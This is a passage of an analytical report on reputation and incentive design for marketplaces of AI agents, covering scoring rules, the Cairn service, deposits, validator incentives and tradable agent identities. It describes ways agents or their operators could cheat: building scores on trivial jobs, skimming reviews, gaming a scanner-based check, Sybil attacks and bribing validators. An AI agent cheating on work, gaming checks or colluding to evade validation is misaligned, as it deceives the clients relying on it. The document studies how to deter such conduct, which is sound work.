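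The market could remedy this by weighting each result by the value of the job, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested, or by limiting how much any one client can contribute. It could also count failures more heavily than successes, so that reputation is slower to gain than to lose.

The table applies each remedy to two agents. The score-builder does 18 trivial jobs at $1 each for one client and then fails a $40 job for another. The honest agent does 500 small jobs at $1 each for a single client and succeeds in 460 of them. Weighting by value gives a $40 job a weight of 1 and a $1 job a weight of 1/40. The cap scales down each client's results so that together they count as at most three results.

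| Rule | Score-builder after 18 trivial jobs | After the $40 failure | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta rule | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Weighted by job value | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Cap of three results per client | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Each failure counts five times | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Weighting by value does best here, but it makes an honest newcomer on $1 jobs wait forty times as long for a good score. It also rewards an operator that pays its own agent $40 for a trivial review, because the operator gets the money back, minus any fees. Price is also a poor measure of a job's difficulty or the damage a mistake could do.

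The cap is meant for markets where a few raters dominate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that on one of the blockchains hosting ERC-8004 registries, 76 reviewers had submitted an average of 387 reports each. But a cap also penalises an agent with one loyal client, and an operator can get round it by creating more clients.

Counting each failure five times has no effect until the agent cheats, and then it lowers the score sharply. But it also leaves the honest agent with a lower score than the cheat, because an agent makes some honest mistakes over 500 jobs. Validators make mistakes too, and if they wrongly failed 5% of a perfect agent's work, its score would settle at about 0.79. Heavy penalties make more sense where honest errors are rare. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a heavy penalty for agents that report each other's misconduct. Even without that penalty,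 one false report lowers a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/2 under the paper's starting values.

Another remedy keeps the score as it is but limits the jobs it qualifies an agent for. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists a model called Trunits that limits the value of a transaction. If the limit depended on the value of past work, eighteen reviews from $1 jobs might qualify an agent for a $5 job but not for the payment module. A capable newcomer would also have to start with jobs below its ability.

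### Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) combine several of these rules in Cairn, a working service described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. Agents use Cairn to look up a tool, a data source or another agent before relying on it, and to rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score *s* from 0 to 1 and a weight *w*, which is 1 if the rater used the item directly and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. A small language model can produce the ratings automatically from an agent's tool calls.

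Cairn keeps a tally of good evidence, *G*, and one of bad evidence, *B*, which both start at 1. When a rating arrives *d* days after the last one, the old evidence fades and the new evidence is added:

*G* ← 1 + (*G* − 1) × 2^(−*d*/3) + *ws*

*B* ← 1 + (*B* − 1) × 2^(−*d*/3) + *w*(1 − *s*)

Evidence loses half its weight every three days. The published score is *c* × *G* ÷ (*G* + *B*) + (1 − *c*) × 0.5. The confidence *c* is *n* ÷ (*n* + 3), where *n* = *G* + *B* − 2 is the evidence that remains. Cairn reports *c* alongside the score, so a client can tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one. One rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46, which limits the harm a single malicious rater can do.

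A three-day half-life is very short for a record meant to last. If the debugger with 460 successes in 500 tasks stopped work for thirty days, its evidence would shrink to the equivalent of half a task and its score would fall to 0.51. Cairn would then leave it out of recommendations, which require a confidence of 0.3 by default. An agent with a terrible record could also clear its score by waiting a month, although its old ratings would remain visible in the log. An agent that got one perfect rating a day could never score above about 0.72. Such a short half-life may suit a web service that breaks without warning, but it is a very poor fit for a security auditor with one client a month.

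Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with six kinds of agent, using *k* = 5 instead of 3 and averaging the results over 100 runs. Honest agents always answered correctly and rated others truthfully. Faulty agents were right only some of the time, and persistent liars were always wrong, but both rated truthfully. Slanderers gave wrong answers and rated everyone else zero. Colluders served and praised only their own group. Camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while, then always answered wrongly.

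For faulty agents, the final score differed from the true success rate by 0.017 on average. Cairn flagged 95% of camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. After an agent was flagged, it received little work and its bad ratings faded. Other agents then tried it again, and it failed them before Cairn flagged it again.

A reputation system can fail to detect liars if clients refuse to deal with low-scoring agents. Chard and colleagues measured detection by F1, which is 1 when the system flags every liar and nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a score of 0.5 or a confidence of 0.2, because the liars then received no new ratings. Some clients therefore have to deal with doubtful agents to keep the ratings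 coming, and F1 does not measure the harm from the bad answers those clients receive. Kamvar and colleagues had earlier reserved 10% of downloads for participants with no reputation, partly so that newcomers could prove themselves.

Ratings from slanderers did almost no damage while slanderers were a minority. As they approached half the population, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Its detection of colluders failed in the same way once they were no longer a minority. An operator that could easily create enough raters would therefore defeat the system, and Chard and colleagues accept that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

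Bad agents are also easier to catch in the simulations than they would be in a market for code reviews. In the simulations, honest raters know immediately whether an answer was right, and a camouflaged agent fails every time once it starts misbehaving. A reviewer that skimmed one job in twenty, and whose missed flaws were discovered months later, would be much harder to catch.

The field test used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. It gave 73% of the agents an average above 0.65 and about 10% an average below 0.35. These ratings barely correlated with the agents' popularity on the site. A second model's ratings of 3,306 of the comments correlated strongly with the first's (0.85). But both models could misjudge comments in the same way, and nobody checked whether the highly rated agents did reliable work.

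Cairn's search was also worse at finding tools and data sources with mostly negative ratings. In a separate test on 218 tools and sources, Chard and colleagues described a task and checked whether the top five search results included the tool or source an agent had used for it. That tool or source appeared 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for the rest. This is because reports of failure tend to resemble the task description less than reports of success do.

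## Theory of incentives at validation points

A score like Cairn's deters cheating only if the agent's operator stands to lose more from getting caught than it would gain. That depends on how often validators check, how much cheating they catch, and how much extra income a good record brings.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a code-reviewing agent with a good record has one chance to cheat, worth *g* dollars to its operator. A validator checks the job with probability *p*, and a check catches cheating with probability *d*. If the agent is caught, its record becomes a newcomer's. Let *V*ₕ be the value today of all the operator's future income with the good record, and *V*₀ the value with a newcomer's. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned one job later, which is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the business might end before that job.

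Cheating brings in *g* and costs δ(*V*ₕ − *V*₀) with probability *pd*, so honesty pays when

*g* ≤ δ*pd*(*V*ₕ − *V*₀)

The agent earns *f*ₕ per job with a good record and *f*₀ while it rebuilds a lost one, which takes *T* jobs. After that it is back where it was. The loss is therefore the fee difference over *T* jobs, with later jobs counting for less:

*V*ₕ − *V*₀ = (*f*ₕ − *f*₀)(1 − δᵀ) ÷ (1 − δ)

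If a good record brings in $2 more per job, the discount factor δ is 0.99 and rebuilding takes 50 jobs, the operator has $79 to lose. If validators check one job in five and catch 90% of the cheating they check, the expected loss from cheating is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.9 × $79, or about $14, so cheating is profitable on average when it gains the operator more than that.

The table changes one number at a time.

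| Change | Largest one-off gain deterred |
|---|---|
| None | $14.1 |
| Validators check one job in twenty | $3.5 |
| Checks catch 30% of cheating | $4.7 |
| A good record brings in $4 more per job | $28.2 |
| Rebuilding takes 10 jobs | $3.4 |
| Rebuilding takes 200 jobs | $30.9 |
| δ is 0.95 | $6.3 |
| Cheating comes to light 100 jobs later | $5.2 |
| Checks wrongly fail 5% of honest work | $10.7 |

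Each additional month an agent needs to rebuild its record helps less than the one before. Even if the agent could never rebuild it, the limit would be about $36, because distant income is worth little today. Delayed detection matters a lot in code review, where a missed flaw may not surface until the fourth month.

Deterrence depends only on the product of *p*, the chance that a job is checked, and *d*, the chance that a check catches cheating. A scanner that runs on every job and catches a tenth of the cheating therefore deters as well as a perfect expert who checks one job in ten, provided the operator doesn't know in advance which jobs the expert will check.

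The last row needs a more general condition. Qazi (2026), of the investment firm Volt Capital, derived one in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* for networks of independent providers that sell storage, wireless coverage or computing. Deterrence depends on how much more often cheats fail checks than honest agents do. If a check wrongly fails honest work with probability *w*, then *d* − *w* replaces *d*, which is a small change in the example. The larger effect is that honest agents sometimes lose their good records, so a good record is worth less. By Qazi's formula, an honest reviewer in the example would have a good record only 61% of the time, even though validators wrongly fail just one job in a hundred.

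### A saving on every job

A thorough review costs the operator $15 in computing and a skim costs $1, so skimming one review saves $14. This is just under the limit, so skimming once should not be worthwhile, but the operator can save the same $14 on every job.

The agent could give up on its reputation and always skim. At worst, it would remain a newcomer forever, earning $2 less per job but saving $14, so it would still come out $12 ahead each time, however good the checks are. The calculation above doesn't cover this case because it applies only if the agent works honestly while rebuilding its record.

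Reputation deters newcomers least, because an agent with no record loses almost nothing by failing. If failing sends an agent back to the start of its 50 jobs, failing the first job sets it back by only one. In the example, that deters cheating only for gains of up to 22 cents. Qazi proves that, for a given gap between the lowest and highest fee, deterrence is strongest when a single passed job is enough to earn the full fee, but this raises the limit only to 36 cents. To deter a recurring saving of $14, a good record would have to be worth about $79 more per job, but the whole fee for the review is $40.

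Reputation works much better when it affects how much work an agent gets. An honest reviewer with a good record earns $25 after costs on each $40 job. A permanent newcomer that charges $38 and skims earns $37 per job, but if it gets only one job for every ten that go to the reputable reviewer, it earns $37 while the reviewer earns $250. This gives an agent with a good record a strong reason to protect it. Newcomers still need closer checks or a deposit until they have a good record to lose.

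### The last task

The condition also assumes that the agent has future work to lose. With ten jobs left, the agent in the example can lose at most ten jobs' worth of higher fees, so the largest gain from cheating that this loss can deter falls to $3.4, and on the last job it is zero. If clients know when the agent will stop working, they have no reason to pay extra for a good record near the end. That weakens the agent's incentive to be honest on the jobs just before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

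Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) noted that an internet seller could build a reputation quickly, planning to cash it out. An AI agent's operator may also face a last task, but not by choice, because model developers retire old versions. If the record belongs to one model version and the developer announces a retirement date, the operator knows when the record will become worthless. An unannounced retirement does less damage. If there is a 2% chance after each job that the version disappears, the largest gain from cheating that the record can deter falls from $14 to about $9 and then stays there. Carrying the record over to the next version avoids the problem, but clients are then relying on results from a different model.

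Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, tried to measure how long operators expect to stay. They studied services in which operators deposit money and run language models for clients, and validators rerun a random sample of the queries. From operators' exits and the cost of locking up money, they put δ at 0.92 to 0.98 per day, a range they describe as conservative. At those values, the limit in the example would be between $4 and $11 for a reviewer doing one job a day. But the exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply a δ of 0.985 to 0.995, which would put the limit between about $12.50 and $16.

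They address the last task by keeping an operator's deposit at risk after the operator asks to leave, with the amount at risk falling steadily to zero over a set period. In their simulations, with penalties deliberately set low, cheating and then leaving raised an operator's profit by 9.3%, compared with 13.5% under a simpler scheme. With the basic penalty set at 20% of the deposit, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. However, the release period has to allow for how long flaws in the work take to surface. If a deposit is released evenly over 120 days and a client reports a missed flaw on day 100, only a sixth of it is left to take. Another solution is to let a departing owner sell the name, but non-transferability rules this out.

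### Adding a deposit

With a deposit, getting caught costs the operator money as well as future income. If it forfeits *s* dollars each time, the condition becomes

*g* ≤ *pd*[*s* + δ(*V*ₕ − *V*₀)]

In the example, deterring a one-off gain of $100 requires a total loss of $556. Lost reputation accounts for $78 of that, so the deposit has to cover about $477. Reputation and deposits are substitutes. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors to generative AI, also finds that a small deposit is enough when misconduct costs enough future revenue.

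The deposit is most useful where reputation is weakest. A newcomer that could save $14 on every job would need to risk about $77 each time, nearly twice its fee. The deposit works even if the newcomer never intends to build a reputation, as long as it has to top up the deposit after every forfeit.

Shang and colleagues examined schemes that take only part of the deposit after each detection and don't require the operator to top it up. If each detection takes 20% of what remains, five detections leave 33% of the original deposit, so the penalties shrink while the saving from cheating stays the same. A deposit just large enough to deter one act of cheating is therefore too small to deter a long series. At δ = 0.95, with one query in a hundred checked and 20% taken each time, the deposit has to be 3.8% larger to deter a series. If the chance of a check multiplied by the share taken is 10%, it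 has to be almost three times as large. Qazi avoids this problem by assuming that every provider restores its full deposit before working again.

Taking the whole deposit at the first detection also closes the gap, but one mistaken check would cost an honest operator the full amount. Even with the newcomer's $77 deposit, an honest agent would lose an average of about 77 cents per job if validators wrongly failed one job in a hundred.

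Some evidence from ordinary firms suggests that reputation needs to be supplemented with financial incentives. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic used data on recalls and share prices to estimate a model in which a defect signals low effort. Reputation made up 8.3% of firm value, and welfare was 26% of what it would have been with ideal effort. In the model, a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy closes this welfare gap. This is similar to slashing, with the subsidy compensating firms for the tax. The estimates depend on the model being right about why defects occur.

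### What one failure puts at risk

Capability-scoped records make clients' choices more accurate, but they can weaken deterrence. Suppose the reviewing agent also debugs, writes tests, translates and drafts documentation, and earns the same from each. If one failure ruined its standing in all five, the operator would have $395 to lose and the limit would be $70. If the failure affects only the security-review record, the limit is $14 again.

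A market could let failures partly carry over to an agent's other records. If a failed security review reduced the value of each of those records by a quarter, the limit would be $28. But wrongful failures would carry over too, and an agent that was merely weak at translation would lose debugging work for no good reason.

A reputation system would do better to treat incompetence and dishonesty differently. A missed flaw should count only towards the operator's reputation for security reviews, but a fabricated test result should count in every scope because it is evidence about everything the operator does. But a validator who finds a missed flaw often can't tell whether the reviewer skimmed or tried and failed.

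Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the value of future business is held fixed, misconduct becomes more attractive as more of an agent's reputation survives it. This supports letting the consequences of misconduct carry over.

### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

In the analysis so far, every agent gains the same amount from cheating. Gatta and colleagues model a gain that grows with reputation. This fits agents that handle clients' money, because a trading agent with a good record manages larger sums and so can steal more. It fits the code reviewer less well, because skimming the code saves $14 regardless of the reviewer's record.

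The agent's score *F* and track-record depth *M* both run from 0 to 1, and *v* is again the volume of business they bring in. Each period the agent either works honestly, choosing a quality *q* between 0 and 1, or takes what it can. After honest work, the two numbers change as follows:

*F* ← (1 − λ)*F* + λ*s*(*q*)

*M* ← (1 − ρ)*M* + ρσ(*F*, *M*)

Here *s*(*q*) is the feedback for quality *q*, and σ is the amount of new activity clients can see. The parameters λ and ρ set how quickly the record changes.

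An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of volume. It pays for quality and the cost of tying up its deposit, which is a share κˢ of the volume. If the agent cheats, it takes a share θ of the volume, forfeits the deposit and pays a fixed cost κᴿ to get back into business. The temptation to cheat is the value of cheating now, including whatever the agent can earn afterwards, minus the value of staying honest. A better record raises both values, so it can increase or reduce the temptation, depending on which value rises more.

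When records change very slowly and there is no deposit, temptation rises with reputation if θ is greater than *f* ÷ (1 − β), where β is the model's discount factor per period. The expression *f* ÷ (1 − β) is the present value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and *f* at 0.06 in most of their simulations. At β = 0.9, the future fees are worth 60% of one period's volume, so taking 70% at once is more profitable, and the temptation grows as the agent becomes more trusted. At β = 0.95, the fees are worth 120%, so a better record makes the agent safer.

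#### Keeping the name or starting again

After cheating, the agent may keep its name, in which case the bad feedback lowers its score but it keeps the depth of its record. Or it may have to start again under a new name, with both score and depth near zero.

An agent that cheats loses far less business by keeping its name than by restarting under a new one. Suppose its score and depth are both 0.9, both update by 10% a period, and volume is the square root of *F* × *M*, as in the simulations. If it cheats once and keeps its name, its score drops to 0.81 and its depth barely changes, so it loses only about 5% of its business, compared with 99% if it restarts at 0.01 on both.

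Gatta and colleagues solved the model on a grid of 300 scores by 300 depths and measured the share of combinations in which cheating was the best choice. The share was generally smaller when the agent was forced to restart than when it could keep its name. Somebody has to shut down the old identity, because an operator free to choose would keep the damaged name if it were worth more. A restart also has to be a real setback, but many of the scoring rules described earlier start newcomers at 0.5. With a depth of 0.01, that would give a new agent seven times the business it gets in the simulations.

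#### How large the deposit must be

The model gives a simple threshold for the deposit if the agent looks only at the current period. Ignoring the cost of quality, cheating pays at once for some agents if the deposit, as a share of volume, is below

(θ − *f* − κᴿ ÷ *v*(1,1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

where *v*(1,1) is the volume entrusted to an agent with a perfect record and *a* is the cost per period of locking up each dollar. Take an agent that could steal 80% of the volume and earns a 5% fee, with a restart cost of 0.05, a maximum volume of 1 and *a* = 0.02. The threshold is (0.8 − 0.05 − 0.05) ÷ 0.98, or about 71% of volume.

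For an agent entrusted with $10,000, that is a deposit of about $7,140. Locking it up costs $143 a period, more than a quarter of the $500 fee. Honest agents also bear the cost of quality, which a cheat can avoid. If that cost were 3% of volume, the threshold would be 74%.

An agent that values its future business may stay honest with a smaller deposit. But an agent on its last task has no future business and won't pay to restart, so it needs a deposit of about 77%, again before accounting for quality.

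These figures assume that every theft leads to a penalty. If only 18% did, as in the code-review example, the deposit would have to be more than four times the volume, which few honest operators could afford. The threshold is therefore realistic for thefts that everybody can see, such as an agent disappearing with a client's funds, but much too low for hidden cheating.

#### What the simulations add

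Larger deposits and greater patience among agents generally reduced the share of records at which cheating was profitable. In one set of simulations, with β = 0.9, very slow updates and no deposit, the temptation to cheat rose with reputation. The formula implies that temptation falls with reputation once the deposit exceeds about 14% of volume. A large enough deposit eliminated cheating. The simple formulas matched the full solution when each period changed the record by 0.1%, but became less accurate as the updates grew towards 20%.

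A larger deposit can also make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business. This can happen when the cost of locking up money exceeds 1 − β, or 5% a period at β = 0.95, because staying honest means paying that cost every period. Under the assumptions of Gatta and colleagues, a larger deposit never makes a previously honest agent cheat when records change very slowly. They leave open what happens if holding the deposit costs more than the agent earns in fees.

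The model also covers how hard an agent works if it always stays honest. The quality of its work never rises with the deposit, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable, so a market that relies on large deposits may get agents that don't steal but do mediocre work. Quality also falls, or at best stays the same, as the score improves, since each further improvement brings in less new business. Quality tends to rise with track-record depth, which makes a good score more valuable. None of the parameters comes from data on real agents, so the model shows that these effects are possible but not how large they are.

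### Why a validator would check

All of this takes *p* and *d* as given, but validators have incentives too. Suppose a check costs a validator $10 and the market pays the validator $200 for each careless review caught. If the validator's checks catch 90% of careless reviews, checking pays only when at least 5.6% of reviews are careless. Below that, the validator does better to approve everything unread. Reviewers can then skim safely until there are enough careless reviews to make checking worthwhile again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

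Raising the reward to $2,000 lowers the break-even rate to 0.56%, but no finite reward brings it to zero. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which studies proofs that someone trained a model, reaches the same conclusion for any bounded reward. In its experiments, validators could gain by checking fewer stages than required even when a substantial fraction of the work was dishonest. *It Takes Two* (2024) cites an analysis in which a system for running models on a blockchain settles into constant rates of cheating and checking.

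A market could avoid this problem by planting reviews with known flaws. If 6% of all jobs were planted, checking would be worthwhile even if every real review were careful. Somebody would have to pay for the planted jobs and keep them indistinguishable from real ones.

#### Collusion and audits of validators

Large rewards for catching cheats can make collusion profitable. In the example, a failed check costs the reviewer's operator $78. If the market pays $200 for a catch, the operator can have its agent cheat on purpose, tip off a friendly validator and share a profit of $122.

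More often, the operator would want to buy a pass. It would pay up to $78 to avoid a failure, which is far more than a validator earns from a $10 check. If auditors recheck one validation in ten, a validator caught taking the bribe must lose more than $780, or the bribe is still worth taking. Making reputations more valuable doesn't help, because the operator then offers a larger bribe.

One way to penalise bad validators is to give them reputations too. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, does this for human auditors who vote on whether work is sound. Each auditor's reputation *r* rises after a correct vote and falls after an incorrect one. After an incorrect vote, the auditor forfeits money with a probability that depends on its reputation:

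lowest probability + (highest − lowest) × (1 − *r*)

If the two limits were 10% and 50%, an auditor with a reputation of 0.9 would have a 14% chance of a penalty, and one with a reputation of 0.2 would have a 42% chance.

But "correct" here means agreeing with the other auditors, so an expert who finds a flaw everyone else missed loses reputation, and a colluding majority gains it. An earlier framework, *TRUST* (2025), also uses computers and language models as auditors, but leaves them out of its incentive analysis because it assumes they are always correct. That assumption is poor for code review because several copies of one model may miss the same flaw.

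#### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction uses agreement between validators to set their pay when nobody knows the right answer. It adjusts the payments, for example by paying more for agreement on a rare verdict, so that a validator can expect to earn the most by reporting what it found. If a market instead paid the same for any matching verdicts and 95% of the work under review were sound, a validator that always approved would match a careful one about 95% of the time.

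Giving validators the right incentives gets harder as agents become more honest. *It Takes Two* notes that payments based on the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard formula, grow without limit as the probability of cheating approaches zero. It suggests that a more promising method is to compare validators' answers over several tasks, which doesn't require knowing in advance how common cheating is.

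Validators may also have reasons to lie that are unrelated to these payments, such as owning a rival reviewer. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that counters such motives with side payments between the participants, and that gets stronger results if some of them are always honest. The paper's own model covers cases where somebody tampers with the evidence before the validator sees it.

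#### Working for the check

Even an honest, diligent validator can reward the wrong work. If the validator checks a code review by running a security scanner, the reviewer can run the same scanner, report what it finds and never read the code. That reviewer will pass as often as a careful one. Qazi proves that no deposit or loss of reputation can deter such a shortcut when the only possible results are pass and fail, because the shortcut doesn't make failure more likely. He expects the problem to be worst for computing and AI services, where validators sample outputs and cheap substitutes keep getting harder to detect.

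Heavy penalties can make things worse by encouraging work done only to avoid failing. A reviewer that is penalized for missed flaws but not for false alarms could report every unusual line of code as a possible vulnerability.

### Records that stop responding

The honesty condition assumed that one detected failure wipes out a good record, but most scoring rules penalize a failure much less. Under the Beta rule, one more failure lowers the score of the debugger with 460 successes in 500 tasks from 0.918 to 0.917. An operator with that record could skim now and then with little effect on its score.

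Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that this is a general problem when clients see only noisy results. In their model, a long-lived player deals with a series of clients who each appear once. The player is either a committed type that always works carefully or a normal type that prefers to skim. Clients can't tell which type they face, and even careful work sometimes turns out badly.

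Clients' doubt about whether a player is normal or committed to careful work helps the player at first. In one example, a trusted player earns 2 by being careful and 3 by skimming, and careful work looks good 90% of the time while careless work does 10% of the time. A player that clients know to be normal can then average at most 1.875. If clients think it might be the committed type, a patient enough normal player can expect an average close to 2, because it benefits from imitating that type.

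The benefit doesn't last. As results accumulate, clients' beliefs settle, and one more bad result hardly changes them. The player can then skim occasionally with almost no harm to its reputation, but over time its many small lapses show clients what kind of player it is. Cripps and colleagues prove that clients almost surely learn this eventually, unless careful work is in the player's short-term interest anyway. The result concerns the very long run, and an AI agent may well be retired before then.

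Perfect checks can prevent the problem, because a single lapse exposes the player. The other solution is to keep clients uncertain. *Reputation in Markets*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024), describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm's type may change at random each period. The firm can then sustain constant effort if the cost is low enough. If the type never changes, the firm eventually has no reason to keep making an effort, and if the type changes every period, past results are useless. For AI agents, this supports discounting old results at a moderate rate, since an agent that may have changed has to keep proving itself.

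Models disagree about how the length of a track record affects effort because they differ in how much each new result moves the score. In Holmström's classic model of careers, which Wolitzky also covers, effort falls as the record gets longer because each new result changes the average less. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a longer record tends to raise effort. They assume that the score moves just as fast however long the record is, as it does under exponential averaging. Holmström's conclusion fits the plain Beta rule better.

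Incentives also depend on which results become public. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) finds that when clients learn mainly about successes, a firm's incentive to invest in quality weakens as its reputation grows, because another success adds little to an excellent reputation. When clients learn mainly about failures, the incentive strengthens as reputation grows. Code review is closer to the second case, because clients hear about a review when somebody exploits a flaw it missed. Established reviewers therefore have good reason to be careful, while those with poor records may stop trying.

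### The fear of looking bad

A record can also push a good agent into doing the wrong thing. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case in which the wish to look good destroys all the value of the relationship. In the version Wolitzky presents, each car brought to a mechanic needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good one wants to do the right repair, but customers can see only which repairs the mechanic did in the past.

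After a long run of cars that really did need engines, the good mechanic looks like a bad one. One more engine would drive customers away, so it does a tune-up even if the car needs an engine. The next customer expects this and stays away. That makes the previous engine the one that drives customers away, so the mechanic has the same incentive one car earlier, and the reasoning continues back to the first customer. If the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one costs 2, a mechanic with a discount factor above 0.75 never gets hired at all, even if bad mechanics are rare. (This assumes that customers would always hire a mechanic they knew to be good.)

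A reviewing agent that keeps recommending expensive rewrites could face the same suspicion. It might approve a module that needs rewriting just to show that it isn't inventing work for its operator.

The trap depends on customers seeing which repair was done but never learning whether it was the right one. A validation point that examines the car, or the code, would remove much of the pressure, which is a reason to record whether a recommendation was correct as well as what it was. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when customers have long-term interests too, since a customer who expects to return has a reason to hire a mechanic now and find out what it is like. The trap also disappears if enough mechanics (more than a third, with the payoffs above) always do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation.

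## Theory of tradable names and cheap identities

If reputation can't be transferred, an operator about to leave the market can earn nothing more from its agent's good record, so it has no reason to do its last jobs carefully. An operator that could sell the record would want to keep it good to the end. Economists have long made this argument about the names of firms, and it is the best case for letting reputations be transferred.

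### Selling a name at retirement

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated a name from the seller using it. A seller buys a name for a price *p* and deals with one client, who trusts the seller because the name has no record of abuse. The seller earns 1 by honouring that trust and 2 by abusing it. An honest seller can then resell the name for *p*, but abuse makes it worthless. Honesty yields −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1 and abuse yields 2 − *p*, so honesty pays when *p* is greater than 1. Although each seller works only once, a seller who abuses trust loses the name's resale value.

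This works only if everyone expects it to. If clients trusted nobody, names would be worthless and sellers would abuse any trust they got, which would prove the clients right. In this model, a name is also either clean or ruined, so a clean name can't improve.

*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) models reputations that can rise and fall. Sellers work for two periods. Good ones succeed with a fixed probability, and opportunistic ones succeed as often only if they make a full effort. Clients pay in advance and see only the history of the seller's name. Without a market for names, an opportunistic seller makes an effort in its first period to earn more in the second, then stops trying. With a market, a successful name sells for exactly the extra income it will bring the buyer. A retiring seller therefore gains as much from one more success as a young one does,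 and Tadelis calls the resulting incentives "ageless".

The same thing happens with the code-reviewing agent from the honesty condition. Its good record is worth $79 to the operator, and an honest buyer would pay up to that amount. The largest cheating gain the record can deter on the operator's last job therefore rises from zero to $14, the same as in mid-career.

However, this works only if the operator is caught before it sells the name. If a missed flaw surfaces four months after the review and the name has already been sold, the seller keeps the $79 and the buyer is left with a damaged name. The market could hold back the payment for a few months, but it might as well hold a deposit, which doesn't require a sale.

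### Who buys a good name

When names can be sold without clients knowing, a good name does not guarantee a good seller. In the model in *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999), sellers always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good ones. If there were, clients would pay a large premium to sellers with good names, and an opportunistic seller would want such a name even more than a good seller would, because it has worse prospects without one. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) reaches the same conclusion for a market with sellers of many abilities, where the most able sellers cannot set themselves apart by buying the best names.

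The equations of the 2002 model can be used to calculate how much less informative a successful name becomes when names are traded secretly. Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are opportunistic, make no effort and always fail. Without trade, everyone with a successful name is good. With trade, half of the successful names in use have been bought. If good and opportunistic sellers buy these names in proportion to their numbers, only 75% of the holders are good. The premium that clients pay for a successful name falls from 0.50 to 0.33, where 1 is the value of a successful job. Young sellers then have less reason to work hard, though retiring sellers now have some because they can sell their names.

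In their 1998 working paper *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson asked which names different buyers prefer. Their firms are either competent, and can choose high or low quality, or inept, and can produce only low quality. In their model, competent entrants are most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept entrants buy either low reputations or high ones, which they then run down.

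A buyer can exploit an agent's record for a long time if the scoring rule responds slowly. Suppose the new owner of the debugger with 460 successes in 500 tasks installs a cheap model that fails every check. Under the plain Beta rule, the score falls to 0.5 only after 420 failures, which takes about 2,100 jobs if validators check one in five. Many clients would leave sooner, but the buyer could still afford to outbid an honest operator that planned to pay for a better model.

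Researchers disagree about whether trade in names helps on balance. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with a finite number of generations and found that trade in names never improved the outcome and sometimes made it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, considered an endless series of generations in which sellers differ only in ability. In their model, hidden sales reduce what a good name earns while its owner is working, and the owner recovers the difference only by selling the name at retirement. Because money received later is worth less, every generation after the first is worse off, and fewer sellers enter the market.

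In Marvel and Ye's model, trade in names keeps some sellers out of the market. If entry is expensive, too few sellers enter even without trade, so banning sales of names raises welfare. If entry is cheap, too many low-ability sellers enter, and trade helps by deterring some of them. Starting an agent is cheap, so the model seems to support letting people sell agents' reputations. But a market could also discourage excessive entry by charging a fee, which wouldn't make its records less reliable. The model also leaves out effort, which is the basis of the strongest argument for trade.

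### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Several of the theory's assumptions fit AI agents well. Operators can change names at almost no cost, clients often can't see who controls a key, and even a long-lived company can face a last job when a model is retired.

Other assumptions in these models fit AI agents badly. In the models, everyone learns whether each job succeeded, but most code reviews are never thoroughly checked. The models also treat ability as fixed, whereas an operator can pay for a better AI model, so someone who buys a good name may be able to match its past performance. Marvel and Ye allow each seller only one name at a time, which limits the supply of good names to the number of successful sellers, but an operator can run fifty agents and build up fifty names. Clients in the models also know how often names change hands and lower their trust accordingly. Client software that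 accepts any agent with a score above 0.9 does not make this adjustment.

### The price of a replacement

The case against tradable names is that an operator that gets caught can buy a new one. If a good identity costs *B*, the operator never loses more than *B*, and the honesty condition becomes

*g* ≤ δ*pd* × min(*V*ₕ − *V*₀, *B*)

This limit makes no difference in Tadelis's 2002 model, because a name costs exactly the extra income it brings, so an operator that loses one pays the same amount to replace it. The limit matters when good names sell for less than that, for example because many operators are leaving at the same time or because someone can manufacture good records cheaply. Under the plain Beta rule, eighteen trivial jobs are enough to earn a score of 0.95, so a specialist could produce such records in bulk and sell them for perhaps $20.

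The table shows the largest one-off gain from cheating that the reviewer's record deters at each price.

| Jobs left after this one | No sales | Good names cost $79 | Good names cost $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | $14.1 | $14.1 | $3.6 |
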